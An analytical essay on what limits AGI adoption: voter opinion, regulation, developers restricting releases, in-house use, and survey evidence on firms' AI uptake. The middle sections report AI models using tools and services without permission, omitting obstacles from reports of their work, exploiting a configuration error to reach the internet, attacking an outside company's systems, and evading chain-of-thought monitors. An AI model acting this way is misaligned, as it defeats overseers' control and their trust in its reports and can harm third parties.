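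Polls suggest that voters would support strict rules. In a spring 2025 survey of about 3,000 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% chose a policy in which the government would maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% chose the alternative, in which it would develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The share who would vote for a ban is probably well below 80%, because few people oppose safety in the abstract and the question didn't mention what people would lose through slower progress or any particular use of AI.

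In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, while 39% said they would feel comfortable. Pew did not tell respondents that the AI was as good as a doctor, and many of them may have doubted its accuracy. In the occupational surveys described earlier, support for automation nearly doubled once respondents had to imagine better and cheaper AI.

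Public opinion also needs a way to become law. In Washington, an organised group with a clear grievance provided one by attending the council's hearings, while passengers who might have had a safer or cheaper ride did not know they would benefit. California's unions got their bill through both chambers, but employers' objections had helped to narrow it. This pattern would favour organised, licensed professions such as medicine and law over claims checkers and junior programmers, who are mostly unorganised.

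Wider use can also make a safe machine look more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the company's crash rate per mile had fallen every year since 2023. A voter who hears that crashes tripled may want fewer robotaxis on the road. An AGI that handled a hundred million medical consultations a year would lead to many news stories about its mistakes, even if it made them less often than doctors do.

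### Whether larger gains would force governments to allow it

The usual reply is that refusing AGI would cost too much. If one country banned it, firms in a country that allowed it would undercut that country's firms, and it would lift the ban. Erdil and Besiroglu use this argument to support their estimate of only a 10–33% chance that regulation would block explosive growth.

Past refusals of technology are weak evidence that countries would refuse AGI, because most of them cost little. AI Impacts estimates that refusing nuclear power has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year. For an economy the size of Germany's, which produces about $5 trillion a year, $30 billion is 0.6% of output. Suppose two countries began with the same output, and the one that allowed AGI grew at 20% a year while the one that refused it grew at 3%. After ten years, the first would produce 4.6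 times as much as the second. No government has refused anything so valuable. But if AGI raised growth only to 5%, the difference after ten years would be about 21%, and a government could hide a loss of that size for several elections.

Geoengineering is the exception among technologies that countries have held back from using, since its estimated benefits run to trillions of dollars a year. Rivalry has not led any country to deploy it. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and take all of the blame, whereas AGI would mostly benefit whoever used it.

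Competition also depends on whether the work can move elsewhere. A business leader in Washington warned the council that Maryland or Virginia would allow robotaxis first, and the bill still failed. Washington had little to lose, because a taxi in Virginia cannot carry a passenger across Washington. Nursing, teaching and construction are local in the same way. Insurance claims can be checked anywhere, so a country that banned AGI from checking them could lose its insurers unless it also restricted insurance sold from abroad. Most of the jobs in Alexander's definition of AGI can also be done anywhere, which is a reason to expect refusal to fail there sooner than in hospitals or on the roads.

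Rules on office work are also harder to enforce than rules on driverless taxis, which anyone can see, or nuclear plants, which take years to build in full view. People outside a firm cannot easily tell whether an accountant wrote a report or signed one that an AGI had written. A rule that reserved accounting for accountants would probably keep some accountants signing reports while AGI did most of the work.

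Larger gains can also strengthen opposition, though. Most of what a firm saves by replacing a worker is that worker's pay, so larger savings across the economy usually mean that more people have a reason to vote against the technology. Washington's bill offered to share the gain through retraining and bargaining rights, but council members still doubted that it would help the people who lost work. Taxi drivers are a small share of any electorate, whereas an AGI that could do most knowledge work would threaten the jobs of tens of millions of American voters at once, including many of the lawyers and officials who write the rules.

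## Developers that hold AGI back or use it only in-house

Even if every government allowed AGI and every firm wanted it, its developer could limit access to it. The developer might keep the system for its own work, sell it only to a few approved customers, or sell a version that is blocked from doing some kinds of work.

### Why a developer might not sell

A developer might think AGI too dangerous to sell. A buyer could use it to break into computer networks or plan a weapon, or the system could take actions its user never authorised. Either could lead to lawsuits or government investigations. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers.

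Selling AGI also makes it easier to copy, because a rival can buy access, collect the system's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for the GPT-6.2 models it released in November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's safety report.

The developer may also have a better use for its chips. While chips are scarce, an hour of AGI sold to a customer is an hour that the developer cannot use itself, so it gains by selling only if

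price − expected cost of harm − expected loss from copying > value of the hour in its own work

The running cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice between selling the system and using it in-house. In the earlier example, the insurer would pay at most $10 an hour, which is the $50 wage minus the costs of integration, errors and the human premium. If harm and copying cost the developer $2 an hour on average, selling would bring in $8 before the running cost. A developer that gained $30 from an hour of its own research would turn the insurer away if it had too few chips for both. With enough chips, it would do both, since $8 more than covers the $5 running cost.

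But each additional copy that a developer put to work on its own research would be worth less. The first 10,000 copies might each be worth $200 an hour and the millionth only $4. A developer with chips for several million copies would make more money by selling the work of most of them. Profit is therefore a good reason to keep some AGI in-house but a weak reason to keep all of it.

A developer could start its own insurer or law firm and keep all the savings from using its AGI, instead of renting the AGI to existing firms. Only one firm would use the AGI, but the effect on competitors and their staff would be much the same as if many firms had adopted it. The new firm would need licences and customers.

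Competition limits how long a developer can profit from holding back AGI. If a rival sells a similar system, the developer loses sales and protects little by keeping its own secret. Thezvi reports that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about level, so neither company could count on a long lead.

### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, meaningfully approximated AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In Epoch AI's own work tests, even its successor fell short of the standard for an employee. But how companies released their strongest models in 2026 is the best available guide to how they would release AGI.

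Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws by itself. This ability would help attackers as well as defenders. TensorFeed reports that about 12 vetted partners had access through Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme. By June Anthropic had widened access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Both are minor sources, so these numbers are approximate.

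OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but held back some of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to organisations doing defensive work through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

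For other work, most paying customers waited only days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that approved organisations got the model first, and that OpenAI promised it to subscribers and developers "in the coming days". Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI left the model switched off for large organisations until an administrator enabled it.

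OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. The Citizen quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). That persistence would have made the model more useful to an employer, but it also made it harder to trust, because in tests the model sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission.

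Customers soon got a replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI said the new model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Origo had reported that OpenAI could use GPT-6.1 Astra as a base for further training, so the new model may have given customers some of GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities.

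OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi, says that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault, though the fault in GPT-6.2 may have been milder. The company apparently weighs such faults against a model's other qualities rather than treating any one as disqualifying.

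OpenAI also paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. It resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What the developer held back | From whom | Reason | How long |
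|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone except selected organisations | It could help attackers find software flaws | Still restricted in June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Everyone except approved testers and, later, approved defenders | Risk of attacks on well-protected systems | From 3 September; OpenAI also restricted these abilities in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | All customers | It exceeded its permissions and reported its work poorly | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation |
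| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI's own staff | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. A company might restrict a launch because it thinks its model is dangerous or because it has too few chips to serve many customers.

These cases suggest that developers would release AGI in stages and without some of its abilities. They are weak evidence that a developer would keep it back for years. The restrictions that lasted were mostly on cybersecurity, which the insurer in the earlier example does not need for checking claims. But OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that seem unrelated to cybersecurity and some that run for a long time. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task would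 simply stop. An insurer would then need staff to restart it, which would add to its running costs.

### Large effects from a few users

AGI could affect people who never used it, even if its developer sold it to hardly anyone. Mythos Preview is a small example. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic's programme for the model led to fixes for 271 flaws in one round of updates to the Firefox web browser. Everyone who installs the updates is safer, whether or not they use AI.

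An attacker with the same model could do great harm by finding a single unfixed flaw. Slow adoption would not protect against this, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. Restricting release helps as long as the restrictions hold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The rest got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also has separate systems to detect misuse. Controls on who can use a model can fail too. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, an online group worked out the web address of Anthropic's restricted model, partly through a contractor's access.

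Military and intelligence agencies could also use AGI without any wider adoption. A government can pay from taxes, keep its use secret and affect countries that have no access to the system. The same blog post lists the US government among the first testers of Astra's full abilities. But governments can also refuse powerful systems. According to Semafor, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI launched Astra. A military that wanted AGI would still have to test it, connect it to secret networks and train people to use it, though it might accept more risk during a war.

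The largest effects from a single user could come from recursive self-improvement, which would not require any outside firm to trust the system or change its own practices. If AGI took a few months to design each successor, the developer could be several generations ahead by the time a hospital finished its trial of the first version. The later systems might be capable enough to change the world through weapons, new technologies or new companies, regardless of what most firms thought of the original.

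### How much AI research the models already do

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading supervised work may not amount to automating it, so the 26% is not directly comparable with the 50% that Sarma and colleagues suggest.

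OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement but rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Thezvi quotes OpenAI saying that Astra is the first model at this level that it has released externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. In the tests, models had to find out why past experiments had failed, write fast programs for one of OpenAI's chips and shorten the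 time needed to train a small language model. Thezvi calls the improvement on the training task a huge jump. A computer or a researcher can check the results of all three tasks fairly easily. The tasks are weaker evidence of whether a model could choose which experiments were worth running.

Both companies produce these measures themselves and have reasons to want particular results. A high figure may impress investors but may also attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues note that laboratories may be reluctant to develop or share such measures for competitive and regulatory reasons. If a company kept its best system in-house, its own reports might be the only early sign that AGI existed.

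Even accurate figures would not measure how much faster research was going. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster (1/0.74). The gain could be larger if Claude also helped with the rest or did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people had to spend much of their time checking Claude's work.

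So far there is no clear sign of sustained acceleration in what the models can do. Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it rose at a similar rate between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On OpenAI's own version of the index, thezvi finds it hard to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra is on the trend or above it. But Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research as recently as February, and a new method can take months to reach a released model, so the index could not yet show much effect from work done in August.

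### What in-house use would still need

A developer using AGI for its own research needs chips both to run the AGI and to test its ideas. The weak-link formula from earlier shows how much this could matter. Let W be the amount of research work, E the computing power used for experiments, and both equal 1 at the start:

speed of research = 1/(0.5/W + 0.5/E)

Suppose running enough AGI to do 100 times as much research work as before would take half of the chips used for experiments, and doing ten times as much would take 5%.

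| Case | Research work (W) | Computing for experiments (E) | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times the work, on additional chips | 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 100 times the work, on existing chips | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten times the work, on existing chips | 10 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| Ten times the work, with each experiment four times as informative | 10 | 3.8 in effect | 5.5 |

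With these invented figures, the company would gain nothing by running 100 times as much research work on its existing chips, since it would have too few left for experiments. Running ten times as much is close to the best it could do, and research would go less than twice as fast. In-house AGI would have much larger effects if it learned more from each experiment, as Besiroglu thinks it would. The formula may also understate what a researcher can do without more computing power, since some improvements come from mathematics or better code and need few experiments.

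More chips would also speed up research, but the developer would have to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic were already making operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. If either stopped selling its newest models, it would depend on sales of older ones. Rivals would soon sell equally capable models for much less, because the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Investors might cover the difference if they expected a large enough reward later. Slow adoption by outside firms could therefore slow research inside the developer by reducing its income and investors' confidence.

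The developer also needs to trust its own system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes isolating Astra more strictly during development, monitoring everything it did, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends, before internal use. OpenAI says that similar monitoring of customers' use takes significant computing power, so monitoring its own use presumably does too. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. But it was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. If later models became harder to monitor, the company might have to check their research more slowly or leave them out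 of its most important work.

Keeping AGI in-house does not remove the legal risk either. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the most serious known case, agents attacked an outside company's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests. An AGI used only in-house could do the same, and its developer would be responsible for the damage.

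Demand limits the effects of in-house AGI more for some uses than for others. For example, a better AI model can be useful to its developer before anyone buys it, but even if AGI designs a new drug in an afternoon, the drug is worth little until patients have taken part in trials, a regulator has approved it and someone has paid for it.

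## What the uptake of AI so far shows

Firms can already buy AI systems that write working software and draft contracts, yet in most firms people still do nearly all the work. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to slow diffusion, in which products, training, organisations and laws take years to catch up with what the systems can do. Patel calls that explanation "cope" and thinks AI has spread slowly outside coding because the models cannot do most jobs.

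His main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could do their work, he argues, firms would be spending trillions on it. This inference works only if firms quickly buy whatever is good enough, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan deny. The opposite inference, from high test scores and low use to slow diffusion, works only if the tests measure the ability to do a job. Low use fits either reading because it is the product of two unknowns:

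share of work AI does = share it could do reliably × share of that work firms hand over

The figures in the table are invented. They show how the two readings can agree about today and disagree about AGI.

| Reading | AI could do reliably | Firms hand over | AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion, today | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Missing capability, today | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Slow diffusion, soon after AGI | 60% | 10% | 6% |
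| Missing capability, soon after AGI | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Once AI systems can do a whole job reliably, their use will jump if limited capability was the obstacle, but will lag for years if the obstacle is slow diffusion.

The two sides agree about the present more than their language suggests. In 2025, *AGI is not a milestone* noted that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the work needed to make a general model dependable in one field, which they count as part of the slow path to economic effects. Patel would attribute it to a missing ability. Their real disagreement is over the second factor in the formula and how long it would stay low once the first was high.

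### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses, each once every 12 weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. An executive order by President Trump requires the new name. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives all three wordings.

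Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the wording of the survey question, which changed in November 2025. That month, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used answers to the old question to estimate that firms using AI employed 11% of American workers, one percentage point lower than before, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the new question, the equivalent share was 32% between November and January, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, finds that when the wording changed, the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A manufacturer that used AI to write advertisements but not to make anything could truthfully have answered no to the old question.

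The switch to the name "Super Intelligence" seems to have confused some firms. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering yes barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The data do not prove that the new name caused the rise in "don't know" answers.

The wording of the question stayed the same for almost eleven months between the two changes. In that time, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to figures a consultancy compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each month, half of American firms would use AI in some function by late 2029. Some of the rise could reflect different firms answering, because the Bureau draws a new sample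 every year and last did so in late July 2026, but the series shows no obvious break at that point.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count workers rather than firms. Allen notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, and large firms use AI more. A survey of workers therefore gives a higher figure than a survey of firms. In the main survey of workers, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). A worker who tried a chatbot once could answer yes.

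Surveys of managers give the highest figures for uptake. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 1,719 people around the world by the consultancy McKinsey. Over two-fifths of the McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI were chief executives or others of that rank, who may feel pressure to report progress.

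| Survey | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, second question | Firms using AI in any function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by jobs | Workers whose firm uses AI in any function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
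| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Published in 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The surveys agree much more closely that most users do little with AI. In Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs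 survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme, in which 86% used AI but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Scaling is closer to what AGI would require. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. The share of organisations scaling them in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

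### ChatGPT, the PC and the internet

ChatGPT has spread quickly. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026, counting anyone who sent a message in a week. But much of this use is personal. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of consumer accounts by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year before. Widespread use for things like recipes and homework is weak evidence about whether an insurer would replace its claims checkers with AI.

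Generative AI's early lead over the PC, which Kapoor and Narayanan conceded, depends on counting use at home as well as at work. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports a similar lead over the internet, which had reached 20% of the public after two years. Part of this speed is due to earlier technologies, because chatbots reached people who already owned a phone or computer and paid for an internet connection. At work, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC did, with 28% of employees using it for their jobs in August 2024.

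Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62% of Americans in one survey said they used generative AI somewhere in their lives. Only a quarter of those users did so every day. Surveys of use at work have begun to give conflicting results, according to the Lab, with two showing a continued rise towards 50% and one a fall.

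The PC is an awkward precedent for Patel because firms bought PCs quickly but took years to get much out of them, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect to happen with AI. However, PCs could not do anybody's job, and the systems in these surveys mostly cannot either.

### What changes when people use it

The most careful study of pay and hours is now dated, since it covers only the first two years of chatbots. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at about 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records and compared changes in pay and hours between users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and did not encourage use. They found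 no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

Users in the study said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, a little over an hour a week. Even if employers had passed all of these savings on to workers, pay would hardly have changed. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers used them, against 47% where they did not. The tools and occupations were the same, so the difference came from the employers or from the kind of worker who joins an encouraging one. This is direct evidence that something other than capability affects uptake. But savings were small even in the encouraging workplaces, where most workers already used the tools, which suggests that faster adoption of those particular systems would not have achieved much.

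Later surveys of firms had similar results. Nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it. That figure was about the same as in 2025, even though the share of firms scaling AI had risen.

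A diffusion theorist can easily explain the gap between 80% and 37%. If an analyst finishes a report an hour early, the firm gains nothing until someone finds a use for that hour. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and significant value had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Similarly, factories gained from electricity only after changing their layout. However, the first group had just 92 respondents, and firms may redesign their work because the tools already suit it.

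The other explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but people could make the same mistake about any tool, so a survey in which 80% of people feel more productive does not establish that 80% are.

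Managers have also overestimated what AI would do to jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% said it had, and 39% expected a reduction in the following year. Firms predicted their own use of AI much more accurately. According to TechInformed, over 20% told the Census Bureau in late 2025 that they expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

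### Where the extra code went

Software is the field where AI does the most work, so it best shows what happens to a firm once AI takes over a large task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. Developers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of these requests, and their number grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice the load.

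The company coped partly by having people review a smaller share of requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some requests automatically. People still reviewed more than twice as many requests as before because the total had grown. Reviewers accepted AI's requests as often as others, although AI's were larger and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Acceptance doesn't prove quality, because reviewers with twice the load may approve changes without checking them carefully, and faults can take months to appear.

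The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan expected human checking to become the bottleneck, and it did. But the company took months, not decades, to let machines do part of the checking.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's account of September 2026. Releases could rise so much less than coding activity if, for example, writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 0.36/2.8 + 0.64, or about 77%, of the original time, so a team can produce 30% more releases. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers.

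The flat downloads reflect a different kind of limit. Users have only so much use for new apps, whoever writes them, so downloads could stay flat even if an AGI did all the work of a release. But downloads don't measure improvements to old software or tools built for use inside one firm. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing itself with coding agents.

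### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were already replacing people, junior programmers and customer service staff would probably be among the first affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have tracked these workers in the records of ADP, which processes payroll for many American employers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update they put this group's employment 19% below that of their peers, though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

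There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Advertisements for software developers began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. American interest rates were rising sharply that year, technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and a tax change had made it more expensive to employ people to develop software. The Stanford researchers reply that the gap remains when they compare exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm. This comparison accounts for any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but a firm facing higher interest rates may well cut new software projects first, and junior programmers with them.

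Broader data do not show a large effect either. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had started before generative AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms. That figure could hide losses concentrated among a small group, and firms can shrink by not hiring, which a manager may not count as a reduction. The paper also finds that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations around it were more likely to have cut jobs.

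AI probably accounts for some of the fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but the current evidence does not show how much. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that would be far from replacing a profession.

### Why software went first

In software, uptake jumped in late 2025 when capability did. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", and two months later he said he had never felt so far behind. Tens of thousands of other programmers went through the same change that December. Wiblin attributes it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which failed at individual steps rarely enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. This is a fairly clean case because employers, laws and the training of programmers hardly changed in those two months.

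This supports Patel's reading, but not his account of what was missing. Wiblin notes that agents became useful without visible progress on continual learning, the ability to learn a job through experience, which Patel considers essential. Patel also expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning more than $100 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Either models can be worth paying for with less of that ability than he thought, or firms adopt limited tools faster than he expected.

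Firms adopted coding agents more slowly than programmers did. In May and June 2026, about half a year after that December, only about two in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation was scaling coding agents, though the figure was 31% at large organisations. Half a year is short compared with electrification, but it is already longer than the jump would take in Patel's picture of AGI.

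Wiblin gives three reasons why AI developers concentrated on coding: programmers are well paid, better coding speeds up the developers' own research, and a computer can check automatically whether code works. Automatic checking lets a developer train a model on millions of attempts, rewarding those that succeed, and lets a buyer easily find out whether the finished system has done its job. For the buyer, it lowers both the running cost of reliable work and the expected loss from errors. Evidence from software alone therefore cannot separate how good the models are from how easy their work is to check.

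Comparing sectors helps show how the need for permission affects AI use. The table gives the share of firms using AI in any function in spring 2026. The figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except for health care, which is from Kent Applied.

| Sector | Firms using AI | Rules on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Information (software, media, telecoms) | 39.7% | Mostly light |
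| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Heavy |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | Heavy |
| All sectors | 19.8% | |
| Retail | About 14% | Light |

AI use across sectors seems to follow the kind of work more closely than the amount of regulation. Finance and health care are both heavily regulated, yet finance ranks second and health care ranks above retail. Within health care, nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Both work under strict rules, but a doctor's office has far more paperwork per employee, and chatbots can help with tasks like writing referral letters but not with physical care like lifting patients.

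These figures show only whether a firm uses AI at all. Rules about who must sign, drive or decide affect how much of its work a firm can hand over to AI, as radiology and robotaxis show. An insurer may use AI to summarise every claim while a person makes every decision, and the Census Bureau would count it the same as an insurer that had automated its whole claims department.

The Census Bureau's survey leaves out government, but the US Government Accountability Office counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Officials said their difficulties included federal rules, too few technical staff and tight budgets. In McKinsey's survey, 17% of respondents in the public and social sector had built software in-house with coding agents instead of buying it, compared with 41% in technology, though only 71 people from the public sector answered. Only 12% of the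 public-sector respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, half the rate in technology, so the price of the systems did not hold most of them back. Much of an agency's output, such as a benefits decision, is also harder to check than code, and an error in it can be challenged in court.

The effect of integration is clearest in the difference between large and small firms. In the Census figures that Willison charts, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in October 2026. Use did not fall steadily with size, since it was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. A one-person business can open a chatbot for almost nothing, but connecting an agent to a firm's records involves the kind of fixed cost that deterred the smaller insurer in the earlier example. This would also explain why small organisations in McKinsey's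 survey made no progress with agents while large ones did. Larger firms are also more likely to have at least one person using AI because they have more employees.

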